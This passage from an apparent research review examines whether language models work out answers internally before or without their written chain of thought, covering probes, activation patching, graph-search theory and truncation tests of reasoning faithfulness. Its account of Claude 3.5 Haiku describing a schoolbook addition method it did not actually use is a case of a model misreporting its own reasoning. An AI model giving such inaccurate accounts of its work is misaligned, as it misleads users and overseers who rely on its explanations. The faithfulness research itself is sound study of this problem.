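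*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) repeated the experiment and read B at 64% and A at 32% before the chain, somewhat above the current figures. It then ran a stricter test that swapped parts of the activations between pairs of nearly identical problems. This test found no evidence that the sub-answer was present before the chain, and it showed that the model computed the sub-answer from the two addends during the chain. But the swap was inconclusive at the positions before the chain, and weaker tests on the same model suggested that the sub-answer was already present there. One of these tests set the part of the activations that encodes B to a different value, without removing the digits copied from the problem, and the B that the model wrote changed in 30% of pairs.

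The choice of probe can also make a value look absent. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a "linear" probe at the equals sign predicted the number a model was about to write poorly, while a logistic probe and a small neural network reached about 92% accuracy. This is probably a minor concern for the equation chains, because a logistic probe also uses weighted sums and then picks the most likely class, much as Kudo and colleagues' probes pick one of ten digits.

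### Which earlier text each step depends on

Activation patching gives evidence that doesn't depend on a probe. Kudo and colleagues divided the activations of Qwen2.5-7B on Level 3 problems into blocks, each covering one equation and four layers. They replaced one block at a time with activations from another problem, kept the surrounding text fixed, and checked whether the next digit changed to the correct digit for that other problem. They tested the 5 in "B = 5", the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", and the final answer.

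The digit in "B = 5" depended on the written line "B = 2 + 3" directly before it. Patching the same equation in the problem statement had almost no effect on the digit. If the model had added 2 and 3 while reading the problem and then used that result, the patch should have changed the digit. This was clearest in the Qwen models other than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the other model families, the problem statement weakly influenced the digit.

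The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended on the line "B = 5", not on "B = 2 + 3", so the model copied the result it had written instead of adding 2 and 3 again. In general, a patch worked only in the equation the model was writing, the last equation that stated the necessary numbers, or the last one that stated the value of a relevant letter. Kudo and colleagues call this a recency bias. It means that the model reads each result from the latest place where it appears in the text.

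In the earlier version of the paper, one experiment patched the problem's activations to match B = 2 + 4 but kept the original written chain, which had "B = 2 + 3". The final answer agreed with the written chain on every test problem. When the model wrote its own chain after such a patch, the final answer always changed. The patch also carried over the new addends, which the model could have added in writing, so this second result does not show that the model used a sum it had formed in advance.

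A model can also lose a correct value. When Llama-3.2-3B got Level 3 problems wrong, the probe for B had often decoded the correct digit at an earlier step. In one case, the probe correctly decoded B as 4, but the model wrote 0.

### Examples that show every step

The three worked examples make it predictable that the model will get to write each step, so it can wait to do each addition until the line that states it. A value that appears late in these results might therefore appear earlier under other conditions.

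Kudo and colleagues tried two variations that bear on this. At Level 4, they replaced the examples of the same level with more general ones, which moved the early scores by less than two points. But the model still wrote out its steps, so this does not remove the problem. The second variation shortened the text that Qwen2.5-7B wrote on two-addition problems:

| What the model writes | B readable before writing | A readable before writing | Correct answers |
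|---|---|---|---|
| All six equations | 50.5% | 17.9% | 100% |
| Only the results ("B = 5, A = 6") | 69.7% | 34.8% | 99.5% |
| Only the answer ("A = 6") | 69.1% | 40.8% | 77.8% |

More of the answer was readable beforehand when the model was going to write less, so the 17.9% partly reflects the format. Still, even when the model had only the answer to write, fewer than half of the final answers were readable before the output began. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* found no such shift. Its probes read A at 32% within the problem statement whether or not a chain followed, and B at 64% with a chain and 63% without.

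Qwen2.5-7B solves most of these problems without written steps. When it writes only the two results, its accuracy returns to almost 100%, which fits the patching evidence that later steps use written results.

### A sum that fits in one pass

Larger models can add two two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel routes. One uses the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5, and combining the two results gives 95.

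When a user asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but the model did not use it. Instead of working through the columns in order, the model's internal method does its two parts at once, which suits a network with a fixed number of layers. The model wrote the explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer.

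The circuit for last digits also works outside sums, such as when the model predicts the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959. When researchers replaced the part for "6 plus 9" with the part for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the circuit affects the output.

The same model can also chain two operations without writing out the intermediate result. Given (4 + 5) × 3, it computes 9 internally and uses it to reach 27. By default, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing "9", but when the text indicates that more steps follow, later layers can use the 9 as an intermediate result. How much arithmetic a model can do in one forward pass therefore depends on the model and the calculation, as Lanham and colleagues' experiments with easy and hard additions also suggest.

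For longer calculations, a model may write out a method without following it. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes a test for this in long multiplication, where the model writes partial products and then adds them up. The experimenters change one partial product and let the model write the total again. They conclude that the model is following its written method if the new total reflects the change, and that it recalled the product directly if the total stays the same. The second conclusion is less certain, because the model may have corrected the error.

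### Moving activations from a chain into a direct answer

School word problems add language to the arithmetic, and probes for single digits are no longer enough. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) patched activations between two runs on the same GSM8K problem. The model reasoned step by step in one run and was prompted to give only the number, without steps, in the other. They replaced the activation vector at the last position of the number-only prompt with the vector of one token, at one layer, from the step-by-step reasoning. The model then generated up to 400 more tokens.

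Without a patch, Llama-3.1-8B solved 84.6% of the problems with a chain and 8.7% directly, while Qwen-2.5-7B solved 89.2% with a chain and 19.8% directly. At least one patch led to the right answer on 99.5% of the problems for Llama and 99.7% for Qwen, including nearly all the problems on which the original chain had failed. Of the 211 failed chains from Llama, only six had no successful patch. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the activations often hold enough information to solve a problem even when the chain ends in a wrong answer.

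The figures above 99% come from many attempts per problem. Patching a chain of about 170 tokens at half of the model's 32 layers gives some 2,700 attempts, and a problem counts toward these figures if just one succeeds. In failed chains, the median share of successful patches was 8.1%.

As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced each vector with a random one of the same length. Only 20.7% still produced the right answer, so the real vectors clearly carried something useful. But that is still about 135 successes per problem on average, so a search with random vectors would probably also have found a right answer for most problems.

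Patches succeeded more often when the model then wrote out its work. It was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote full reasoning, 51.8% when it wrote only equations, and 10.8% when it gave just an answer, which is close to its 8.7% without a patch. Many successful patches therefore seem to work by overriding the instruction not to show steps, so that the model solves the problem in writing. In one example, the original chain reached the correct flight time of 5 hours but then wrongly subtracted 3. After a patch from the word "Rate", the model wrote a new, shorter calculation that stopped at 5.

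The positions that worked best also suggest that the patches did not pass on a calculated number. If they had, patches from tokens that state results should have done well, but in Llama-3.1-8B these succeeded 19.2% of the time, compared with 41.8% for patches from verbs. Patches from the first quarter of the chain, where the model had done less of the calculation, succeeded more often than those from the last quarter. When the model had enough room to write, patches from the best single position and layer in the first quarter recovered up to 80% of the problems, not far below its ordinary accuracy with a chain.

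For 92.7% of the problems, at least one patch led to a correct answer immediately, with no working. This is weak evidence that the model had solved the problem before writing, because there were so many attempts and some vectors came from places where the chain states its answer. Corruption tests on GSM8K show more directly which written steps matter.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026), Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the method to 25 tasks, including logic puzzles, object tracking and commonsense questions. For each question, they averaged the vectors that had produced the right answer when patched in, then subtracted half the average of those that had failed. Before the model answered directly, they turned its last vector to point in the resulting direction, without changing its length.

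With the new direction, mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 52% to 86% for Qwen-2.5-7B. With full chains of thought, they reached 69% and 77%. The models wrote an average of 19 tokens with the new direction, about a tenth as many as in a full chain.

The comparison with ordinary reasoning is unfair, however, because the experimenters used the correct answer to decide which patches had succeeded. On a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes", the successful vectors are those that made the model answer "yes", and their average may do little more than push the model towards that word. Results for Qwen-2.5-7B on a set of questions about causes are consistent with this. A probe trained across questions barely separated successful vectors from failed ones (AUC 0.52), yet directions built for each question raised accuracy from 56% to 86%.

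Arithmetic is less open to this objection, because the models still wrote out steps. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 39 tokens on GSM8K, down from 179 in a full chain, and 55 on multi-step calculations, down from 140. It used 3 on logical expressions with a true-or-false answer. On one GSM8K problem, it answered 121 when asked directly, but with the new direction it wrote "$21 + $50 = $71". Much of the prose in a chain therefore seems unnecessary for arithmetic, but the models still needed to write the calculation, even with a direction chosen using the correct answer.

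When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all questions in a task, the benefit disappeared and accuracy was 46% and 50%. They also trained a model to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt alone, but accuracy again stayed at the level of direct answering.

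## Counting and graph search

The equation chains in the arithmetic experiments needed at most three additions in a row. Counting a digit in a string or following edges through a graph repeats one simple step as many times as the experimenter chooses, so these tasks show more clearly how far ahead of its written reasoning a model has the answer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used one probe to compare three such tasks with mathematics problems, logic puzzles and factual questions.

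### One probe for twelve tasks

The probe, called Tele-Lens, takes the activation vector h at one token and one layer and computes

h̃ = GeLU(hA)B, p = softmax(h̃L).

The matrix A compresses the vector to 256 numbers, GeLU is a simple nonlinear function, and B expands the result to the original size. L is the matrix the model uses to turn its last vector into a probability for every token. Xu and colleagues left L unchanged and trained A and B, separately for each layer, to predict the answer the model went on to give, whether right or wrong. Other versions of the probe predicted the next eight tokens or the total length of the reasoning. Tele-Lens can detect nonlinear patterns that a linear probe would miss, but it uses the vector from only one position at a time.

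Xu and colleagues applied it to two models. The first is Qwen3-32B, an open model whose thinking mode can be switched off. The second is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, so it was trained to reason by reinforcement learning on 48,000 problems from the same kinds of task. Its chains of thought average about 1,300 characters after this training, compared with 10,600 for Qwen3-32B. They treat the second model as an upper bound on planning because it was trained on these tasks and reasons without detours.

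The twelve tasks form three groups. A program generated the problems in the first group, which require an explicit procedure. The second group contains mathematics and logic problems, whose steps the model has to work out for itself, and the third tests knowledge and reading. Every answer had to be a single token, so Xu and colleagues turned the mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, in percent correct:

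| Group | Task | Chance | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit procedure | Parity | 50 | 46.8 | 80.9 |
| | Cycle | 50 | 45.4 | 96.6 |
| | Subsum | 10 | 8.4 | 94.7 |
| Mathematics and logic | GSM8K | 20 | 49.0 | 97.9 |
| | MATH | 20 | 39.3 | 97.7 |
| | AIME (competition mathematics) | 20 | 33.3 | 76.7 |
| | MuSR (deductions from stories) | 20 | 55.8 | 65.5 |
| | Zebra (logic grids) | 16.7 | 50.6 | 90.2 |
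| Knowledge and reading | CommonsenseQA | 20 | 77.6 | 82.3 |
| | MMLU | 25 | 78.8 | 91.4 |
| | QuALITY (questions on stories) | 25 | 92.6 | 97.3 |
| | GPQA (graduate science) | 20 | 42.6 | 63.8 |

Only on the three generated tasks is direct answering no better than guessing.

### Parity, digit by digit

A parity problem asks whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a string of 5 to 100 digits. In one example, Qwen3-32B has to count the sevens in 71270777577717. It writes the running count after each digit. The count reaches 8 at the twelfth digit, stays at 8 after the thirteenth, which is a 1, and reaches 9 at the last, so the answer is "odd".

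Xu and colleagues applied Tele-Lens directly after each of the last few digits. The table shows the probability it gave to the final answer:

| Digits left to count | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised 7B model | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

With one digit left, the readout is still at chance, which could happen even if the model has kept a correct count. In the two parity problems printed in the paper, the target digit makes up 9 of 14 digits and 18 of 41. If about half of the digits match the target, the last one is as likely to flip the answer as to leave it unchanged, so a correct running count doesn't help predict the final result. But the last digit is in the prompt from the start, and a model could combine it with the count one step early. Tele-Lens finds no sign that either model does this.

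Xu and colleagues take the chance-level direct answers on these tasks to confirm the theoretical limits of transformers. That conclusion is too strong for parity, because a constant-depth circuit with majority gates can count. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) also classifies parity as easy, using a different theory based on a limit to how much information can pass from one part of the input to the rest in a single step. If the string is split in two, one bit about the first half (even or odd) is enough to compute the parity of the whole string from the second half.

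Under the same theory, deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros is hard. One symbol can lead the other by any number, so no fixed number of bits can carry the lead across the cut. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that the number of written tokens must grow at least in proportion to the length of the string. In their experiments, the number of reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 used on this task grew roughly linearly with the string's length. Neither theory explains why Qwen3-32B guesses on parity when it has to answer directly, so the reason is probably what the model learned in training. The specialised model also learned parity more slowly than any other task.

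### Following a cycle and choosing numbers

In the Cycle task, the prompt lists directed edges in random order. The edges form either one large loop or two loops of half the size, and the model has to say whether a path leads from one vertex to another. In one example with 16 edges, the question is whether a path leads from v34 to v561. Starting at v34, the edges lead through v791, v17, v664, v464, v640, v658 and v666, then back to v34. Since v561 isn't on this loop, the answer is no.

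A model could sometimes answer before finishing the walk. If it has followed more than half of the edges without returning to the start, the graph has only one loop, so the answer must be yes. But in the example traces from Xu and colleagues, the answer became readable only when the written walk had reached its target or closed the loop.

Subsum asks for the largest sum that can be made from a list without using two neighbouring numbers. The standard method goes through the list and keeps the best total so far:

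best(i) = max(best(i − 1), best(i − 2) + xᵢ).

For the list 2, 4, 6, 6, 1, 8, the best totals are 2, 4, 8, 10, 10 and 18. The model must give only the last digit of the final total, which is 8. At the start of the reasoning, Tele-Lens predicts this digit no better than chance.

The results from probing for reasoning length are consistent with this. The specialised model's early activations predicted the length well for Parity and Subsum, where the reasoning covers the input item by item and its length therefore depends on the length of the list. They did not predict it well for Cycle, where the length depends on the distance between the two vertices, and finding that distance requires walking through the graph. Tele-Lens had the right token among its top five predictions more than half of the time for the next two tokens. Its accuracy fell for tokens further ahead, and held up only on tasks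 such as Parity and Cycle, whose written steps follow a fixed pattern.

### Early signals on questions of fact

On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, the readout of the final answer improves early in the chain of thought instead of staying flat until the end. Xu and colleagues found that on almost every task, the best readout from the opening tokens was less accurate than both Qwen3-32B's direct answers and its answers after full reasoning. They conclude that the early readout reflects a vague impression of the answer, not the result of a plan the model has already carried out.

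A weak probe could produce the same gap, as Boppana and colleagues' failed linear probes showed. The model uses all 64 layers to answer directly, while Tele-Lens reads a single vector (from layer 48 in the main analysis) when the model is about to write reasoning rather than an answer. Still, the result counts against the idea that the model holds its full, reasoned answer at the start in an easily readable form.

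Xu and colleagues also used the early readout to predict which questions need reasoning at all. They let the model write five tokens and measured how undecided the probe was between the 20 possible answer tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 20.

H is 0 if one answer has all the probability and 1 if all 20 are equally likely. If H fell below a threshold at any of these positions, they stopped the reasoning and had the model answer directly.

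With a threshold of 0.1, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions and 12.4% of MMLU questions, but on none of the parity, Cycle, Subsum, GSM8K, MATH, AIME or Zebra problems. Average accuracy over the twelve tasks fell by 0.03 points. Skipping the same number of questions at random in each task would have lowered it by about 0.2 points, judging by the gaps between direct and reasoned accuracy, so the probe seems to pick out questions the model can answer without reasoning.

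The result for parity is still zero at a looser threshold of 0.2. On a task with two possible answers, H is only 0.23 even when the probe is split evenly between them, so this threshold requires just 71% confidence in one answer. The probe didn't reach that confidence on any parity problem for either model. However, Tele-Lens was trained on all these tasks and may have learned that parity problems in general are unpredictable, without estimating the difficulty of each one.

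The method also misses most of the questions that need no reasoning. Qwen3-32B answers 92.6% of QuALITY questions correctly without reasoning, but it skipped reasoning on only 3.2% of them. The specialised model skipped it on 55.6%. An undecided readout at the start is therefore poor evidence that a question needs written steps.

### Searching a graph in parallel

Each vertex in a Cycle problem has only one outgoing edge, so there is only one path to follow. In most graphs, a vertex has several, and finding a path means working out which one leads to the goal. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) found that a transformer can explore all branches at once, whereas a person would try one at a time.

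Researchers trained small transformers to read a list of edges, a start and a goal, and to name in one forward pass the next vertex on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by look-ahead, the number of steps a model must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. Look-ahead can be smaller than the length of the path, because if every wrong branch ends after two steps, searching two steps is enough.

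Training data made a large difference. Random graphs mostly have a look-ahead of one or two search steps, and a model trained on them failed on harder cases. A six-layer model trained on equal numbers of problems at every look-ahead up to 20 steps was almost perfect.

Saparov and colleagues worked out how the models search graphs by changing individual attention weights and vertex labels and tracing the effects. The vector for each vertex stores a set of vertices that can be reached from it. At first this set contains only direct neighbours. In the next layer, the model merges it with the set of a vertex at its edge. Take the path a → b → c → d → e. If a's set already includes c, and c's set includes e, one merge adds e to a's set. The sets can double in size with every layer, and the model updates all vertices at the same time. Saparov and colleagues found this procedure in almost all the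 examples they analysed from well-trained models, but not in an untrained model.

With eight layers, the share of training runs that learned the task still fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, larger models learned no more reliably than smaller ones. A shortage of layers is unlikely to be the cause, because the sets of vertices can double in size with each layer. It is more likely that training often fails to find the procedure.

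Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, turned the doubling into a theorem about models that write out a search. Their starting point is depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end, then goes back and tries another. They prove that for every k ≥ 3, some transformer with k layers can carry out this search with a look-ahead of

L = 1 + 2^(k−3).

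Before writing each move, the model checks whether any unvisited neighbour is within L − 1 steps of the goal, where L is its look-ahead. If one is, the model moves there. Otherwise, it continues with ordinary depth-first search. The look-ahead is 5 with five layers, 33 with eight and 129 with ten.

A model therefore doesn't have to write out 30 steps to search a path of 30 edges. As in the cup problem, merging reduces the work to a few rounds, so a model with enough layers can in principle tell in one pass whether the goal can be reached, or which way to go first.

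This saving depends on the vectors being large enough. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, each vector has to store a set of vertices, so its size grows in proportion to the number of vertices. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that if only a fixed amount of information can cross from one part of the input to the rest, the number of written tokens needed to decide whether a path exists grows at least in proportion to the number of edges. The two results are compatible because a real model's vectors have a fixed size and become too small as graphs grow. Ma and Sojoudi's look-ahead theorem also allows each position to attend to later ones, which standard language models cannot do.

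Language models manage much less look-ahead than these constructions. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested them on star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The model sees the shuffled edges and the end of one branch, and has to name the first vertex on that branch in one pass, with nothing near the centre to indicate which vertex is correct.

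Each training run used branches of only one length. A small transformer trained from scratch learned to handle three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, reached seven with worked examples in the prompt and its reasoning switched off. These figures are generous because a model passed a given length if it did reliably better than chance for at least one number of branches.

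Xu, Jettkant and Ruis attribute the gap to training. Saparov and colleagues' models saw easy and hard problems together and could extend a short search to a longer one, while a model trained only on six-step problems gets no useful signal until it happens to do all six steps correctly. In line with this, the best models trained on shorter branches still beat chance on branches of up to eight steps, although no model learned branches of six or more steps when trained on them directly. When the models could write out the path from the end of the branch back to the centre, they learned 20-step branches in only 20 training updates.

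### Going back from a dead end

Walking backwards along a star's branch never leads to a dead end, because each vertex has only one predecessor. Ordinary search can reach dead ends, and backtracking from them adds written steps. Ma and Sojoudi show that a two-layer transformer can write out a full depth-first search. One attention head favours moving to an unvisited neighbour of the current vertex, and another favours returning to the vertex from which the search arrived. The first head has more influence on the output, so the model backtracks only when the current vertex has no unvisited neighbours.

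The model writes each return as a separate token. If a vertex has eight neighbours that lead nowhere, the model writes sixteen moves to rule them out, one into each neighbour and one back. Look-ahead saves some of these moves when the goal is close enough for the check to find it. When the goal is further away, the model falls back on the ordinary rule and can enter the same dead ends. Ma and Sojoudi point out that exponential look-ahead therefore does not by itself give an exponential saving in the worst case.

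So, at least in this construction, extra layers do not shorten backtracking the way they shorten checking for a path. None of these results proves that extra layers cannot shorten it. A model that explores every branch in parallel does not need to backtrack, and may find the same answer that another model finds by trial and error. A task therefore requires written backtracking only if the model lacks the capacity to search in parallel.

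Search remains hard to learn even when the model writes it out. Saparov and colleagues trained three-layer models to predict the next step of a depth-first search. The models could learn this at every graph size tested, but they struggled more as the graphs grew, and using larger models did not help. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer model can learn the procedure and apply it to new graphs, but they assume carefully designed training data and a first layer that is already in place.

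### The length of a trace and the difficulty of a maze

If a model searches in writing, harder problems should produce longer text. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) discusses maze experiments by Lehnert and colleagues. Some models gave a route immediately, and others first wrote out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. On small mazes, models that gave the route directly did about as well as smaller models that wrote out the search. As the mazes grew, the models that wrote out the search gained a larger advantage. Xiang and colleagues expect the written search to grow as fast as the work A* does, which can be exponential, while the length of the route grows only linearly.

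Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested whether the length of such a search follows the difficulty of the problem. They trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells, each with its A* steps and the best route. Wilson's algorithm generated all of the mazes. The model found a valid route in 80% of new mazes of the same type, and the length of its written search roughly matched the number of steps A* needed.

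Palod and colleagues then removed all the walls from the mazes. The model gave a valid route in only 5 of 100 empty grids, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. Trace length also stopped matching difficulty on mazes from a generator that differed more from the training data. They conclude that trace length depends on how close a problem is to the training data, not on how much computation the problem needs.

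The evidence is strong for this model but does not apply directly to large reasoning models. The model learned to imitate A* traces from a single type of maze, and a long trace that ends in failure is little evidence of how much writing a successful search would take. On other tasks, length does grow with the size of the problem. The specialised model writes longer parity chains for longer strings, and Tomlinson and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's reasoning on graph problems grew roughly in proportion to their size. GPT-5.2 also did much worse when they limited its reasoning too tightly, so at least some of that length was necessary. But on an unfamiliar problem, a model may write a long chain of thought only because it can't find a way to solve it.

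### Two kinds of planning

Planning problems combine local steps with search. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether written reasoning helps equally with both. It used 1,040 questions from ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark in which an agent changes the state of a small world through a fixed set of actions. Some questions ask which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others ask what can ever be reached, or which conditions (known as landmarks) every successful plan must meet at some point.

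Open models with up to 27 billion parameters answered directly, with thinking switched on, or as agents that kept notes in files. Huang and colleagues then fitted statistical models from educational testing to the results. The best compromise between fit and simplicity gave each model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, b₁ and b₂:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where σ turns any number into a probability. Because the two parts multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other.

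The two abilities are called operational reasoning, which covers single actions and their effects, and structural enumeration, which covers everything that can be reached. Switching on thinking in the Qwen3.5 models raised the estimate for operational reasoning by 1.81, while the estimate for structural enumeration fell by 0.39. Larger models were also much better at operational reasoning but hardly better at structural enumeration. With thinking, Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 76.2% of questions about the effects of actions, but only 6.9% of those about actions that can never become possible.

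On the hardest of these questions, results with and without reasoning are equal because the model fails either way, not because it can answer without writing. Probes support this explanation. From the model's activations, they predicted whether a proposed answer was correct with 88% accuracy for questions about the effects of actions, but only about 58% for questions about landmarks and actions that can never become possible.

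Huang and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the reachable states. Its accuracy on questions about what can be reached rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list instead, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly or listed the wrong states. Whenever the program's list was correct, the final answer was too.

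## Truncated reasoning on eight multiple-choice tests

Exam questions don't have a countable number of steps, as graphs and chains of equations do, so nobody can tell from the question alone how much of the work a model has to do in writing. Lanham and colleagues measured this in 2023 by cutting off a model's reasoning at different points on eight multiple-choice tests. They used a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant from Anthropic that has long been superseded, but later studies still use versions of their procedure.

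### Calculating the score

For each question, the model wrote 100 chains of thought. It picked each word with some randomness, so the chains could differ and end in different answers. The chains averaged four sentences. The experimenters made the model answer before the first sentence and after each one, and counted how often its answer matched the one it gave after the same chain in full.

Plotting the share of matches against the share of the text gives a curve that rises to 100%. The score is the area over the curve (AOC), meaning the area between the curve and the line at 100%. A companion paper by Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, approximates such an area with trapezoids. If mᵢ is the share of matches after i of n sentences, this gives

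AOC = (1/n) × Σ ½[(1 − mᵢ) + (1 − mᵢ₊₁)], for i from 0 to n − 1.

In a made-up example, every chain has four sentences. With no reasoning, 40% of the answers match those given after the full chain. This rises to 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% after one, two, three and four sentences. As fractions, the gaps to 100% are 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the averages of neighbouring gaps are 0.55, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05. The averages add up to 1.2, and dividing by four gives a score of 0.30. When chains differ in length, Lanham and colleagues calculate a score for each length and weight it by the share of chains of that length.

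A score of 0 means cutting the text never changed the answer. The highest realistic score is well below 1, because even a blind guess sometimes matches the final answer. If a model guessed randomly among five options until it had all four sentences of its reasoning, its score would be 0.70.

### Eight tests compared

The table shows the scores next to the model's accuracy in percent.

| Test | Content | AOC | Direct | With reasoning | Gain |
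|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28 | 43 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 42 | 43 | +1.0 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 68 | 71 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 71 | 66 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite misconceptions | 0.11 | 59 | 63 | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 82 | 84 | +2.7 |
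| ARC-Challenge | School science, harder set | 0.05 | 88 | 90 | +2.3 |
| ARC-Easy | School science, easier set | 0.02 | 96 | 96 | +0.8 |

On AQuA, reasoning changed more than 60% of the model's answers. When the reasoning was cut off before its last two sentences, the model seldom gave the same answer as it did with the full reasoning. On the three science tests, reasoning changed fewer than 10% of the answers.

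High accuracy accounts for part of this. A model that gets 96% of questions right both with and without reasoning can change its answer on at most 8% of them, so ARC-Easy's score could not have been much higher. Across the eight tests, the score follows direct accuracy closely, with only TruthfulQA out of order, but follows the gain from reasoning much less closely. For example, HellaSwag and MMLU have the same score, although reasoning lowered accuracy on one and raised it on the other.

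LogiQA is the clearest exception to the idea that models depend on their written reasoning mainly where it improves accuracy. Writing out its reasoning raised the model's accuracy by one point, yet its answers depended on that reasoning more than they did on any other test except AQuA. As with Qwen-2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, the reasoning must have turned about as many right answers into wrong ones as the reverse. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found the same pattern in Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, which changed its answer on 42% of LogiQA questions after reasoning while its accuracy went from 43.9% to 41.6%.

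A likely explanation is that the model does not strongly favor one answer to many of these questions. The argument it happens to write then determines the answer without making it more likely to be right, and another chain on the same question might have led to a different answer. One way to check would be to compare the match rate with how often two independent chains reach the same answer. Lanham and colleagues calculated that baseline for a different test but did not subtract it from the truncation score.

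### Inserted mistakes and reworded text

For their second test, Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes and used free continuation. One AQuA question states that 30% of a population own at least one television and that 24% of those own at least four. It asks what share of the population owns at least four. The original chain multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. A second model then changed the 24% to 20%. The first model continued with the false figure, although the question still stated the right one, and arrived at 6%. No option said 6%, so it chose 4.67%. (Lanham and colleagues present this as choosing the nearest option, but 7.2% was slightly nearer.)

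The scores with inserted mistakes ran from 0.52 on AQuA and 0.31 on LogiQA down to 0.07 on ARC-Easy, in almost the same order as before. They were higher than the truncation scores on every test. Part of the increase may come from having the model rewrite the rest of the chain, which can change its answer even without a mistake. But up to a fifth of the inserted sentences may not have contained a plausible mistake, which would lower the scores.

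A third experiment checked whether the reasoning helped because its wording carried hidden information. Another model reworded the beginning of each chain of reasoning without seeing the question, and the original model continued from the new wording. Accuracy stayed nearly the same on almost all tests, so the exact wording probably did not cause the benefit.

The way a model lays out its reasoning can change these scores, even on the same questions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared ordinary chains of thought with chains in which the model asked and answered a series of smaller questions. In a third version, called factored decomposition, the model answered each smaller question in a separate conversation without seeing the original question. The table shows averages over four question sets, with the truncation scores converted to the scale used above.

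| Form of reasoning | Accuracy | Truncation score | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.0% | 0.11 | 9.6% |
| Smaller questions in one text | 85.6% | 0.12 | 28.7% |
| Smaller questions answered separately | 81.8% | 0.21 | 33.6% |

Asking smaller questions within one text left accuracy and the truncation score almost unchanged, but mistakes in the text changed three times as many answers. The model could often reach its answer without the later text, but it still followed a wrong intermediate answer when the text contained one, which truncation alone would not have shown.

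### Larger models and harder sums

To test whether the scores depend on the task or the model, Lanham and colleagues repeated the experiment with a family of models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. They used a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On six, it did so more often than any other model, including the smaller ones, which gained little or no accuracy from reasoning.

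Lanham and colleagues conclude that a model relies on written reasoning only if it is capable enough to use it but not so capable that it can do without it. By this account, the algebra problems in AQuA scored high because they were hard for that model, and a stronger model could answer more of them without written reasoning.

They tested this on sums, setting the difficulty by having the models add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits. In one chain, the largest model added eight numbers in pairs to get 181, 140, 79 and 92, then gave the total of 492. At each difficulty, larger models more often gave the same answer with and without reasoning, and each model did so more often on easier sums. The two answers could rarely match by chance because the models had to write out the number, so a match mostly means that the model could also do the sum directly. The result largely amounts to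 larger models being able to add more numbers without writing out the steps.

Bentham and colleagues repeated both experiments on three families of open models and found a flaw in the multiple-choice measure. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 98% to 100% of questions in most tests, but only because it nearly always chose the same letter. It scored 100% on TruthfulQA, where the dataset lists the correct answer first, but 26% with the options shuffled.

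To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the share of unchanged answers by the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter after the answer options are shuffled. This lowered the high values for the small models, but the values for Llama 2 still rose with size overall. On AQuA, however, where reasoning helped the largest Llama 2 model most, that model's uncorrected share of unchanged answers was 39%, lower than the smallest model's 46%.

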